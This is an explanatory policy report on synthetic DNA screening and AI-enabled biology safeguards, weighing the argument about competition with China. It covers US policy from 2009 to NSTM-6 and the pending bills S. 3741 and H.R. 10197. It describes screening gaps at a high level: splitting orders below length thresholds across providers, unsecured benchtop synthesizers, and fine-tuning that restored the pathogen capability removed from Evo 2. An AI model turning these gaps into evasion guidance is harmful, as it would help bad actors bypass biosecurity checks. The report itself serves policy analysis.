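# National competition and the safeguards on AI-enabled biotechnology research

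## What the safeguards are and why rivalry between countries bears on them

Synthetic nucleic acids are strands of DNA or RNA that companies make to order from a sequence the customer sends. Biologists routinely buy them for work on vaccines, diagnostics, crops and basic research. Someone could also order the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen, so many of these companies check what is being ordered, and who is ordering it, before they fill the order. This check is usually called synthesis screening. A newer set of safeguards applies to AI models. Models trained on biological data can now help design proteins and even the complete genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, and some developers restrict who can use their models or what data the models are trained on.

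Each of these safeguards costs money, takes time, or makes a tool less useful to legitimate scientists. When a government considers tightening them, some people therefore object that a rival country that doesn't accept the same burdens will pull ahead. Those who make this argument are often Americans, and the rival they have in mind is usually China.

### From a computer file to a molecule

A biological design starts as text, which cannot infect anyone. A scientist may write the string of letters, copy it from a public database or have a model generate it. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026) separates design from synthesis and use, and points out that a generated sequence becomes biological material only when someone synthesizes and assembles it. The designer, the synthesis provider and the laboratory can each be in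 a different country, which is a large part of why national rules are awkward to apply.

Safeguards can be applied at roughly five points, the earliest of which is the AI model itself. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can choose who gets an account, log their use and cut off anyone who misuses it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, rate such access control as the most consequential safeguard at the model stage, because monitoring and output checks only work while the developer controls the model. Nobody can enforce either on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A genome model also cannot refuse a suspicious request as a chatbot might, because it processes sequences and has no representation of the user's purpose. Many biological tools are already openly available. Chan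 and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The survey assessed 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

A government or funder could also step in before anyone trains the model. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes a risk-benefit review only for models that are likely to have a capability of concern or whose developers plan to train them on sensitive biological data. The trigger is deliberately narrow because most biological models so far pose no substantial risk, and a review should not delay them.

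Developers can also apply safeguards to training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA, left out viruses that infect human cells. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the omission weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, which makes it less useful to virologists with good intentions. The protection is also incomplete. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further on human-infecting viruses.

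The next stage is the DNA order, where a design first has to become a physical thing. Chan and colleagues call this the natural place for a safeguard. The weak spot is the benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA or RNA in the user's own laboratory, because no outside company needs to see the full sequence. Any check has to be built into the machine or made at the point of sale. In its guidance on *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, recommends that manufacturers identify worrying sequences before the machine makes them and verify who is buying the machine. An international standard for these devices is still in development, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

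The last layer is the laboratory, where a biosafety committee may review the project and the researcher may need a government licence to hold certain pathogens. Chan and colleagues want a human to authorize every safety-critical step in laboratories that run on robots and AI agents. They do not think any single layer is sufficient.

### One gene order, from form to shipment

A graduate student who orders the gene for an industrial enzyme, about 1,000 base pairs long, is paying partly for speed. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (2025), a US non-profit, says in *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* that short strands arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length DNA takes about a week. The student may never notice a screening check that is completed within that week.

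If the student is new to the provider, customer screening starts with a form. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes the version that IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit, offers providers. It collects a name, email, phone number, shipping address, institution and website. The provider compares the name with government watchlists, checks that the email address works and matches the institution, and looks up the shipping address on a map.

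Next, software compares the order with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins. It reads both strands of the DNA and translates them into the proteins they could encode, since two different stretches of DNA can produce the same protein. It looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The international standard covers stretches of 50 base pairs or more. Baum, Berlips, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that SecureDNA, a free screening system, finishes the check faster than most web pages load and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied". The enzyme gene matches nothing, so the provider makes and ships it.

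Now suppose the student works on vaccines, and the gene encodes part of a regulated virus. The software flags the order, and a human expert reviews it. Under the protocol that the main industry consortium adopted in 2009, the expert accepts the order, accepts it with further review of the customer, or rejects it. Further review means stronger proof of identity (such as a video call or a government document), evidence that the customer does this sort of work, and a description of what the DNA is for. A signature from the university's biosafety officer helps a great deal, because the provider then doesn't have to judge the project itself.

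This is the slow, messy part of the process. Carter and colleagues report that customers often describe their intended use only as "research purposes". Some well-regarded laboratories have no formal approval process that could provide a signature. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, scientists at established universities commonly order from private email accounts, so treating such accounts as suspicious works well in Boston but flags honest customers elsewhere. US guidance leaves each provider to set its own criteria for filling an order, which *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* identifies as a source of inconsistent decisions.

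The provider ships the order if the doubts are resolved. Otherwise it can refuse, and US guidance advises it to contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. Members of the industry consortium keep the records for at least eight years.

In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Edward You reduces the procedure to two questions: "What are people ordering? And with what intent?" He represented the FBI when US officials drafted their first guidance, and he thinks the drafters did much better on the sequences than on the people ordering them. The trouble providers have with their customer forms suggests that this is still largely true.

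### Companies screened before any government told them to

The early history matters for the competition argument because providers took on a cost that their competitors could have avoided. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) covers most of it. In 2002, scientists in New York showed that they could produce live poliovirus starting from synthetic DNA. In June 2006, a Guardian reporter ordered a short fragment of the smallpox genome to a house in London, and that summer seven firms formed a first consortium to harmonize their practices. Their motives included safety and preventing clumsy legislation like the 2004 US law against making smallpox, which defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one in the smallpox vaccine.

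In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended mandatory common standards for screening. It also wanted the government to promote universal screening abroad and to make federal research money conditional on using compliant vendors. The national screening policy of November 2026 takes up the funding condition. After the board's recommendations, an interagency group favoured voluntary guidance because officials could update it as the science changed and would not have to set up a regulator.

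While the government deliberated, the industry fought what the journal *Nature* called a "standards war". A group of German firms had drafted a code that required human experts to review suspicious matches. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, announced a rival approach that automatically compared orders against a preselected list, with no human analysis. It was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms were already doing better, and its backers had withdrawn it by September.

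That November the same two companies helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol included expert review. The founding statement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, commits members to screen every gene order and every customer, keep records, reserve the right to refuse and report orders, and obey the law. The five founders said they had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The US health department published its draft guidance eight days after the launch and the final version in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary even for scientists on federal grants, and some in the industry considered it weaker than the standard they had already adopted.

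In at least one case among firms, a cheaper option lost even though two big manufacturers backed it. This is limited evidence against a race to the bottom, because five companies held most of the market and could more or less settle the matter among themselves. The price of DNA has since kept falling while expert review has stayed labour-intensive, so screening takes up a growing share of the cost of an order, as Epstein and colleagues note. A voluntary code also binds only the companies that sign it.

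### The competition argument in four premises

President Donald Trump gave a compact version of the argument in November 2026. CBS's *60 Minutes* asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI in order to stay ahead of China. Trump replied "I don't mind guardrails", but did not want regulations to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). The remark concerned AI in general, but people make the same argument about DNA orders and biological models. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

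1. The safeguard has a cost that researchers or firms notice. Sometimes it clearly does. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, start from the observation that the cost of verifying customers discourages providers from screening. The automated sequence check, on the other hand, takes seconds.
2. Rivals do not bear that cost. This fails if the rival has a similar rule of its own, or if the rule also binds the rival's companies when they sell in the country that made it.
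3. The cost is large enough to move work or sales abroad. A cost can be real and irritating and still too small to make anyone change supplier, let alone country.
4. The loss exceeds the safety gained.

The argument needs all four to hold. Trump asserted that China has no restrictions but left the rest as a question of degree, since a "deep" second place is worse than a narrow one and some guardrails are evidently acceptable. Whether China has restrictions can be checked. Ten days after the Reuters story, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the two presidents taking the opposite positions from those the argument assigns them, although a call for cooperation is far from a rule that constrains Chinese laboratories.

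Regulatory arbitrage means taking an order or a project to the country with the weakest rules. Any customer can do this, but a would-be attacker has a strong reason to, while a university scientist has a purchasing department, a preferred supplier and little reason to hide. A country with a strict rule could therefore keep almost all its legitimate business and still lose much of the protection, because the one buyer it wanted to stop went elsewhere. This is a problem for national safeguards, but it suggests getting other countries to adopt the same ones rather than dropping them.

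### The case for going first

Some advocates of screening see competition between countries as a reason to require it. They argue that a large country that acts early can shape everyone's rules, because foreign suppliers want to sell to its customers and foreign governments would rather adapt existing rules than write their own. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, an advocacy group's submission to the White House science office, Weathers (2025) describes American dominance in DNA synthesis as both a competitive advantage and a vulnerability, and wants screening that preserves the lead. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner makes the commercial case in its title, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. If every company selling to US customers has to screen, a foreign provider can't undercut American ones in that market by not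 screening.

Some evidence supports this view. US officials intended the 2010 guidance to be something that could be extended to other countries. The consortium said its revised 2017 protocol would help members comply with that guidance and other international standards. Britain's 2024 guidance closely resembles the American one. Carter and colleagues compared four policies from 2024 (the US framework, the British guidance, the consortium's protocol and the international standard) and found that they agree on the main practices, such as verifying every customer's identity and asking for more information when an order contains a sequence of concern.

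But it is hard to say who was leading whom. The consortium published its protocol before the US government had a draft, so in 2009 Washington was partly catching up with a group of American and European firms. Copying a voluntary text also takes little effort. No binding global standard exists, and Kato and colleagues observe that the scrutiny an order gets can depend more on which provider and country it goes to than on how risky it is. The voluntary period doesn't show whether other countries would follow a strict and costly American rule as readily as they borrowed American wording.

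### What the countries are competing for

"Falling behind" can mean at least three things, and a safeguard may matter for one and hardly at all for the others. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, treats them as one in *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America's Future?* when it describes a race with China that will decide who shapes the technology for decades.

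Countries compete for research leadership, which means making the discoveries, training the scientists and building the best tools. Safeguards that delay research or withhold data affect this directly. But the commission attributes much of America's eroding edge to other causes, including a fall in federal research spending from nearly 2 percent of GDP in the 1960s to 0.6 percent, and grant paperwork that takes up researchers' time. Compared with these, a DNA check that most customers never notice seems minor, though losing access to a leading biological model might not be.

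Rivalry over sales is different because providers compete on price and delivery time, customers can compare quotes in an afternoon, and a small extra cost could in principle shift orders fairly quickly. The commission accuses China of picking national champions and helping them seize as much of the world market as possible. For DNA synthesis, the competition argument is most plausible when applied to sales, which is also where a rule can most easily cover both foreign and domestic sellers.

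Countries also compete in biotechnology for military advantage. The commission calls biotechnology "the next battlefield" and imagines shelf-stable synthetic blood and fuel that troops could produce in the field. It also argues that mastery of biotechnology is the best defence against other countries' biological weapons, and warns that China has collapsed the barriers between civilian and defence research. All of that may be true, but it has little bearing on screening, because a defence laboratory is about the easiest customer to verify and a state programme can make its own DNA. Chan and colleagues expect states to gain relatively less from AI than weaker groups, because states already have so much capability, though they add that even a modest improvement could matter a good deal in absolute terms. A safeguard that keeps dangerous sequences away from lone actors and small groups should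 leave the military balance about where it was. Military rivalry supplies much of the urgency in the public argument, but anyone who fears that checking DNA orders would make their country lose that rivalry still has to explain how.

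## The United States ties screening to federal research money

The US government pays for a large part of the country's biology research, so it can influence how companies sell DNA without regulating them. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, made this point in a 2015 report quoted by Epstein and colleagues. The institute found that most companies already complied with the voluntary guidance of 2010. It also found that federal grantees and contractors were a large share of American buyers of double-stranded DNA. If they could buy only from companies that screened, it argued, the remaining companies would have a strong incentive to start. Such a funding condition binds only people who accept government research money, and a president can impose it without a new law.

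Two states tried something similar before the federal government did. A 2021 Maryland bill would have fined providers without a state certificate up to $1,000 a day and required anyone receiving state resources to buy from certified providers. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, objected that screening was a matter for federal regulation and that separate state laws would create a patchwork. The bill died before a floor vote. California's 2022 law requires the California State University system to write guidance that steers its purchases to providers with safeguards, but only requests that the University of California do the same. Two bills are a small sample, but they suggest that purchasing rules for public universities may be easier to pass than regulation of companies.

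### The 2024 framework took suppliers at their word

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the White House science office, OSTP, to write a screening framework, and required the agencies that fund research to make compliance a condition of their grants. The White House announced OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) the following April and described it as a way to manage the risks of AI in order to "seize its benefits" in synthetic biology.

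Federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier had to screen orders for sequences of concern, verify that anyone buying such a sequence or a benchtop machine was legitimate, report suspicious purchases, keep records for at least three years and protect its data. OSTP also applied the framework to businesses that make DNA as part of a larger service, including contract research organizations and "cloud labs", where scientists run experiments remotely.

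OSTP planned two stages. From 26 April 2025, providers would screen orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA). From 13 October 2026, the stretch would shrink to 50, making it harder to hide a short piece of dangerous sequence inside a harmless one. Providers would also have to look for groups of short orders that a customer could join into something dangerous, and screen for harmful sequences from organisms that are not on any regulatory list.

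OSTP had already loosened one requirement in September 2024. The April version covered every sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin. After stakeholders commented, OSTP narrowed the requirement to genes from regulated agents that scientists know contribute to disease or toxicity. Epstein and colleagues call this a significant break because the health department's 2010 and 2023 guidance both used the broader definition. The narrower definition should reduce the number of flagged orders, and therefore the amount of expert review, which makes screening expensive.

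The larger weakness was in verifying that suppliers complied. According to a guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, providers could choose their own screening software and should apply standards from NIST, the federal standards institute, where these were available. No such standards were available. Biden's order had told NIST to write the specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to design stress tests, but neither had done so when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

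The requirement relied on suppliers to vouch for their own screening. Under the award terms in the Department of Energy's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Framework* (2024), a grant recipient had to buy from a provider that attested to following the framework. The provider could do that by posting a statement on its website or sending one to the grants officer. The recipient also had to include the same term in every subaward. Relying on attestation did little for careful companies, because a competitor with weak screening could post the same statement and sell to the same laboratories. The opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* makes a similar criticism and calls for formal assessment of suppliers in place of "paper compliance".

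### Eighteen months without a settled rule

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the screening framework's first stage was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. The order limits some research abroad, and it gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. It also aimed to extend screening to research that receives no federal money, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande, 2026).

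The 90-day deadline passed in early August 2025. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page carried a notice that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that an update would follow. In early 2026, Cerles and colleagues reported that no replacement had appeared and that it was unclear how agencies would implement or enforce the old version. The date for the 50-nucleotide stage passed in October 2026. The White House released the replacement on 5 November, 15 months late.

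After May 2025, companies that had prepared for the framework could no longer be sure of the commercial reward for complying, which was access to federally funded buyers that less careful competitors would lose. The main industry consortium had published a new version of its protocol in September 2024, partly to match what OSTP was asking for. Weathers warned in July 2025 that "policy whiplash" between administrations could undermine the market incentives for screening, and wanted Congress to put the requirement into law. It is unclear whether any company cut back in those months, but a provider deciding whether to hire another expert reviewer would have had a reason to wait.

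### How the November 2026 policy works

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also known as NSTM-6. It allows recipients and subrecipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that qualify as "Adherent Suppliers". The most detailed account of the policy is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that has long campaigned for screening.

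Suppose the graduate student who wants the gene for an industrial enzyme works in a laboratory with a federal grant. Once the policy is in force, someone at the university has to check that the supplier is on a public list that the health department and the Department of Agriculture will keep. The supplier has to verify the customer's identity and, because the gene is longer than 50 nucleotides, send the sequence through a "Screener" that NIST has verified. The enzyme gene matches nothing, so the supplier ships it. If the student had ordered part of a regulated virus, the screener would report the flagged order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier would report any concern it couldn't resolve. Either way, the supplier has to keep its records for at least eight years, up from three in the 2024 framework. Members of the industry consortium already kept theirs that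 long.

The biggest change is the role of NIST, which will write the standards for screening, verify that screeners meet them, and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. It will also "red-team" screeners and suppliers by playing the attacker to see whether they catch what they should. NIST will set common timelines and procedures for reports. Drew Endy of Stanford University regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on an article in *Science*.

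The supplier and the screener can be separate companies. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary by a firm that trains research staff in compliance, says that providers, manufacturers and resellers can meet the requirements individually or jointly. This should help small providers, who could presumably use one of the free screening systems if NIST verifies it. It also weakens the version of the competition argument in which only large companies can afford to comply.

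Existing screening software may pass a basic test easily. Cerles and colleagues cite a comparison of six major screening tools on a NIST dataset, in which the tools generally detected more than 95 percent of the sequences they should have flagged and classified 97 percent of sequences correctly. Most already used a default minimum length of 50 nucleotides. Catching someone who is trying to evade screening is harder. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, warn that AI agents may have made many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. The value of NIST's verification will depend heavily on whether it resembles a basic test or a deliberate attempt at evasion.

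The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop synthesizers. NSTM-6 goes further and requires the machine itself to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older ones are already in use, and that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require it. Monrad and colleagues call NSTM-6 a big step, but they consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their own goals and say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing them.

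A violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and a ban of up to five years on receiving more, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government will also treat compliance as relevant to its payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to police what their laboratories buy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects this to create a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers.

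Officials will phase in the requirements over 340 days, and they will take full effect in October 2027. Until then, American scientists can mostly keep ordering as they do now, so nobody yet knows from experience whether the policy slows them down.

### Why the threshold is 50 nucleotides

Esvelt also objects to the length threshold, because someone planning an attack could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them together. Where the threshold is set largely determines how many honest customers the rule affects.

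Cerles and colleagues discussed the minimum length for screening with eight specialists in synthetic biology and biosecurity, asking them to imagine an attacker with undergraduate-level skills trying to reconstruct a pandemic virus. The specialists thought assembling it from strands of about 30 nucleotides would be extremely challenging, and 50 emerged as a practical minimum. They also worried about a lower threshold's effect on the market. Laboratories use very short strands called primers whenever they copy DNA by PCR, a routine procedure in biology. Integrated DNA Technologies, a large American manufacturer, ships roughly 90,000 short custom strands a day to more than 130,000 customers. A threshold of 30 would bring at least some of this trade under the rule and probably generate many false alarms. If a customer ordered a single 30-nucleotide strand that matched a pathogen, the provider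 would find it very hard to verify an innocent explanation.

Monrad and colleagues are less comfortable with the present threshold. They report that gene-length screening is no longer sufficient on its own because new techniques can assemble genomes from short strands, and they want technical and policy solutions for screening ever shorter fragments. If they are right, the government may have to choose between a rule that is easy to follow and one that remains effective. The first premise of the competition argument, that researchers notice the burden of screening, looks fairly weak for most orders at a threshold of 50 nucleotides but would be considerably stronger at 30.

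The specialists suggested ways to make this choice less difficult. One was to screen pools of short strands only when their combined length exceeds 1,000 nucleotides, since someone buying a pool that large is more likely to be assembling the strands. Another was to reserve thorough follow-up, such as notifying the police, for long matches and let providers simply decline short ones. Neither would catch an attacker who spreads small orders over several providers. A screener that served all those providers might notice the pattern, but NSTM-6 lets them use different screeners.

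### Careful companies and their competitors

NSTM-6 addresses competition, though mainly between companies rather than with China. NTI reports that its preamble describes responsible firms as having to compete against firms that skip safeguards. A provider that employs experts to review suspicious orders has costs that a domestic rival can avoid. On this view, careful American companies are at a disadvantage without a rule, and a stricter safeguard helps them.

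The funding condition stops providers that don't screen from selling to federally funded laboratories, but they can still use their lower costs to compete for other customers. NTI observes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and concludes that a rule based on funding can narrow the gap between careful and careless firms but can't close it. Major American synthesis companies apparently agree, since they have endorsed legislation to cover the whole US market. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would do this.

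Foreign providers face much the same choice. The duty falls on the buyer, so the seller's location shouldn't matter. A German or Chinese company that wants orders from a federally funded laboratory would presumably have to qualify as an Adherent Supplier too. If so, the second premise of the competition argument, that rivals escape the cost, fails for these customers. American providers would lose no business to foreign ones by screening, and might gain a little if foreign firms found the American process too much trouble.

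This kind of pressure could also spread screening abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US market-access requirements may lead foreign companies to screen for economic reasons, without a treaty, and recommends federal purchasing rules as one tool. The argument is plausible, but it applies better to a market-access rule than to a funding condition. A market-access rule binds every company that sells in the country, whereas under NSTM-6 a foreign provider can give up federally funded customers and still sell to private American ones. A company that does most of its business elsewhere may lose little by doing so.

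Gronvall objects that the policy applies only inside the United States. It doesn't affect a foreign laboratory that buys from a foreign provider. Cerles and colleagues cite an estimate that only 15 percent of DNA providers worldwide screen their orders for sequences of concern. The share of orders screened is probably higher, because large companies, such as the founders of the industry consortium, are more likely to screen. For someone looking for a company that doesn't screen, however, the share of companies is the relevant figure. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 percent of providers to screen by 2030, which would require a large change outside the United States as well as inside it.

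Under the policy, an American scientist with a federal grant must use a listed supplier, while a foreign scientist need not. If the competition argument has force against NSTM-6, it applies to research rather than sales. How much force it has depends on whether the listed suppliers are noticeably slower or more expensive than the ones American laboratories use today. Many laboratories probably buy from consortium members already, so the change should be small for them.

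### What the condition leaves out

The May 2025 order was meant to cover research without federal funding, which makes up about 25 percent of all human-pathogen research in the United States, according to an estimate cited by Cerles and colleagues. NSTM-6 doesn't bind this research. According to NTI, NSTM-6 calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but includes no details on how to do this and no means of enforcing it.

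The estimate counts research, nearly all of it legitimate, and covers only work on human pathogens, whereas most customers for synthetic DNA are doing something else. How many orders go unscreened depends on what suppliers do. A company that sells to both universities and private firms may screen everyone, if only to avoid running two systems, and then much of the missing quarter would be screened anyway. Nothing obliges companies to do this, but Esvelt hopes that the policy will push them toward it, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to obtain dangerous sequences.

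A rule that covers three quarters of pathogen research could still provide much less than three quarters of the possible protection, because it does not reach an attacker who has no grant.

The public list of suppliers might even help such a customer a little. One goal Monrad and colleagues set is "strategic ambiguity", which means making it hard for a bad actor to tell which providers might let an order through. University purchasing departments need to know which suppliers have qualified, but anyone can compare the list with a web search for DNA companies and see which are missing. Some of the missing companies will screen well but not have applied, so some ambiguity remains. Most of it would disappear if every serious provider joined.

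The same gap makes it hard to argue that the policy will make America lose its lead in commercial biotechnology. A privately funded drug company, the kind of firm that competes most directly with Chinese ones, has no new duties under NSTM-6 unless it also takes federal research money. It can buy its DNA from any supplier. The burden falls mainly on universities and other grant recipients, which compete with foreign laboratories for discoveries but generally don't lose sales when an order takes an extra day.

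Gronvall's broader concern is that many ways of altering DNA don't begin with making it from scratch, so a policy on synthesis doesn't cover them. She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. In 2010 she welcomed the first voluntary guidance because it would cost little and other countries could readily adopt it, but she urged the government to resist calls for anything stricter. By 2021 she was testifying in favour of Maryland's bill to make screening mandatory.

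### The money and authority behind the policy

Almost everything in NSTM-6 depends on NIST. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a programme that predates the policy, and Hopkins considers its benchmarks mature enough to build on. But Endy worries that NIST has a great deal to do in very little time and may not get the money for it. NTI points out that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

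A delay would matter because suppliers can't qualify until NIST has verified some screeners, and grant recipients can't comply with the rule until there are suppliers on the list. If only a few companies had qualified by October 2027, federally funded scientists could face a shortage of permitted suppliers, with higher prices and longer waits. Critics would have much better evidence that safeguards put American research at a disadvantage, even though the cause would be an underfunded agency. Perhaps officials would be more likely to postpone the deadline. The record so far isn't encouraging, since NIST never produced the specifications Biden asked for and OSTP took a year and a half over a 90-day task.

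The policy is also easy to undo. It calls for a review at least every four years, and a future administration can revise it at any time, just as the current one replaced the 2024 framework. A provider deciding whether to pay for verification has to guess how long the requirement will last. NSTM-6 comes into full force in October 2027, about fifteen months before the next president takes office.

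## Bills to bind every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United States

Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the privately funded customers that NSTM-6, the funding policy of November 2026, leaves out. The bills put the duty to screen on companies that sell in the United States, so they would bind foreign providers as well as American ones. If such a rule works as intended, the competition argument could no longer assume that rivals escape the burden, at least for sales inside the United States.

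### What the Senate bill would require

Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. Its opening findings include a warning that the United States is "at risk of losing its biotechnology leadership to foreign adversaries". The bill creates new rules, although people usually cite that risk as a reason to avoid them.

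The Secretary of Commerce would have a year to write regulations covering anyone who makes synthetic nucleic acids and sells them to people in the United States, and anyone who makes or resells synthesizers for the American market. Suppose a privately funded company in Boston orders a gene from a provider in Munich. The provider would have to check the order against the Commerce Department's list of sequences of concern, and verify that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the gene. It would also need a way to send information about worrying orders to a shared system, which would be used to look for customers who split a dangerous sequence among several companies. Companies screening separately under NSTM-6 could miss this pattern.

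S. 3741 provides for audits and for test orders at random intervals, in which someone plays the attacker. A provider that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its certification. The Attorney General could sue violators, and a court could order them to stop or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. (The text still needs work. The penalty clause refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that doesn't exist.)

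Other provisions are meant to limit the burden. Providers could offer a faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and skip customer screening for products that are clearly harmless. A provider that couldn't interpret a screening result could ask the government for help. Commerce would have to review the regulations at least every two years.

The bill would also have NIST set up a "biotechnology governance sandbox", where officials, companies and outside experts could test security tools and oversight methods. Unlike most sandboxes in financial regulation, it would not exempt participants from any rules. One of the sandbox's stated goals is to keep American biotechnology globally competitive. The White House science office would have 90 days to assess how the government oversees biological risk and to plan improvements. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation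 Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, a commentary for the Federation of American Scientists, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcome that review as a practical first step toward clear oversight.

S. 3741 sets no minimum length for the sequences that providers must screen, so the Commerce Department would have to settle whether it should be 50 or 30 nucleotides. The bill doesn't expressly require providers to keep records or to report suspicious customers to the police, though auditors could hardly do their job without records. It would replace earlier federal guidance only where that guidance is voluntary, so NSTM-6 would presumably stay in force.

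### The House bill, and where both stand

Representatives August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced H.R. 10197 on 31 August 2026. PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 10197* (2026), lists its official title as a bill to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and S. 3741 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation.

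NTI sees strengths in each bill and wants the sponsors to merge them. It wants the merged bill to cover every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether their customers are American or foreign, and to have NIST test screening tools against sequences designed by AI. Including all resellers and foreign sales would broaden the Senate bill, S. 3741. That bill covers companies that resell synthesizers, but for DNA it covers only a company that "synthesizes and sells", so a company that only resells DNA seems to fall outside it. It also defines a covered company by its sales to people in the United States, so an American provider that sold only abroad would have no duties.

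Neither bill has become law. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on S. 3741 beyond its introduction. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In November, NTI was already aiming for enactment early in the next Congress.

### Why DNA companies are asking for regulation

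In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories also include Nobel laureates, former national security officials and several people generally wary of regulation. Fortune (2026) opened its story with the AI chief executives setting aside their rivalry.

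The DNA makers' signatures are more interesting for the competition argument. The signers include the chief executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, the chief technology officer of ATUM, and James Diggans, who runs biosecurity policy at Twist and chairs the industry consortium. ATUM, formerly DNA2.0, was one of the two manufacturers behind the cheaper, fully automated screening standard that failed in 2009.

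The signatories want providers to check sequences and customers, and to record what they sell. Records would let investigators trace an attack to its source even if no single order looked suspicious. The signatories concede that the evidence on how much AI adds to the threat today is "genuinely mixed", but argue that screening is useful whatever one thinks about AI. They applaud the efforts in Congress without naming a bill. They also ask states to consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines, to avoid conflicting state laws. Ishan Mehta and Hopkins identify screening bills in the New York and California legislatures.

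Companies rarely ask for rules that cost them money. DNA providers do so mostly because of free-riding, in which some companies enjoy a benefit that others pay for. A provider that screens orders pays for software and expert reviewers, and occasionally delays or loses an order. Screening lowers the chance of a deliberate epidemic, which benefits competitors that skip it just as much. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) describes this as a collective action problem.

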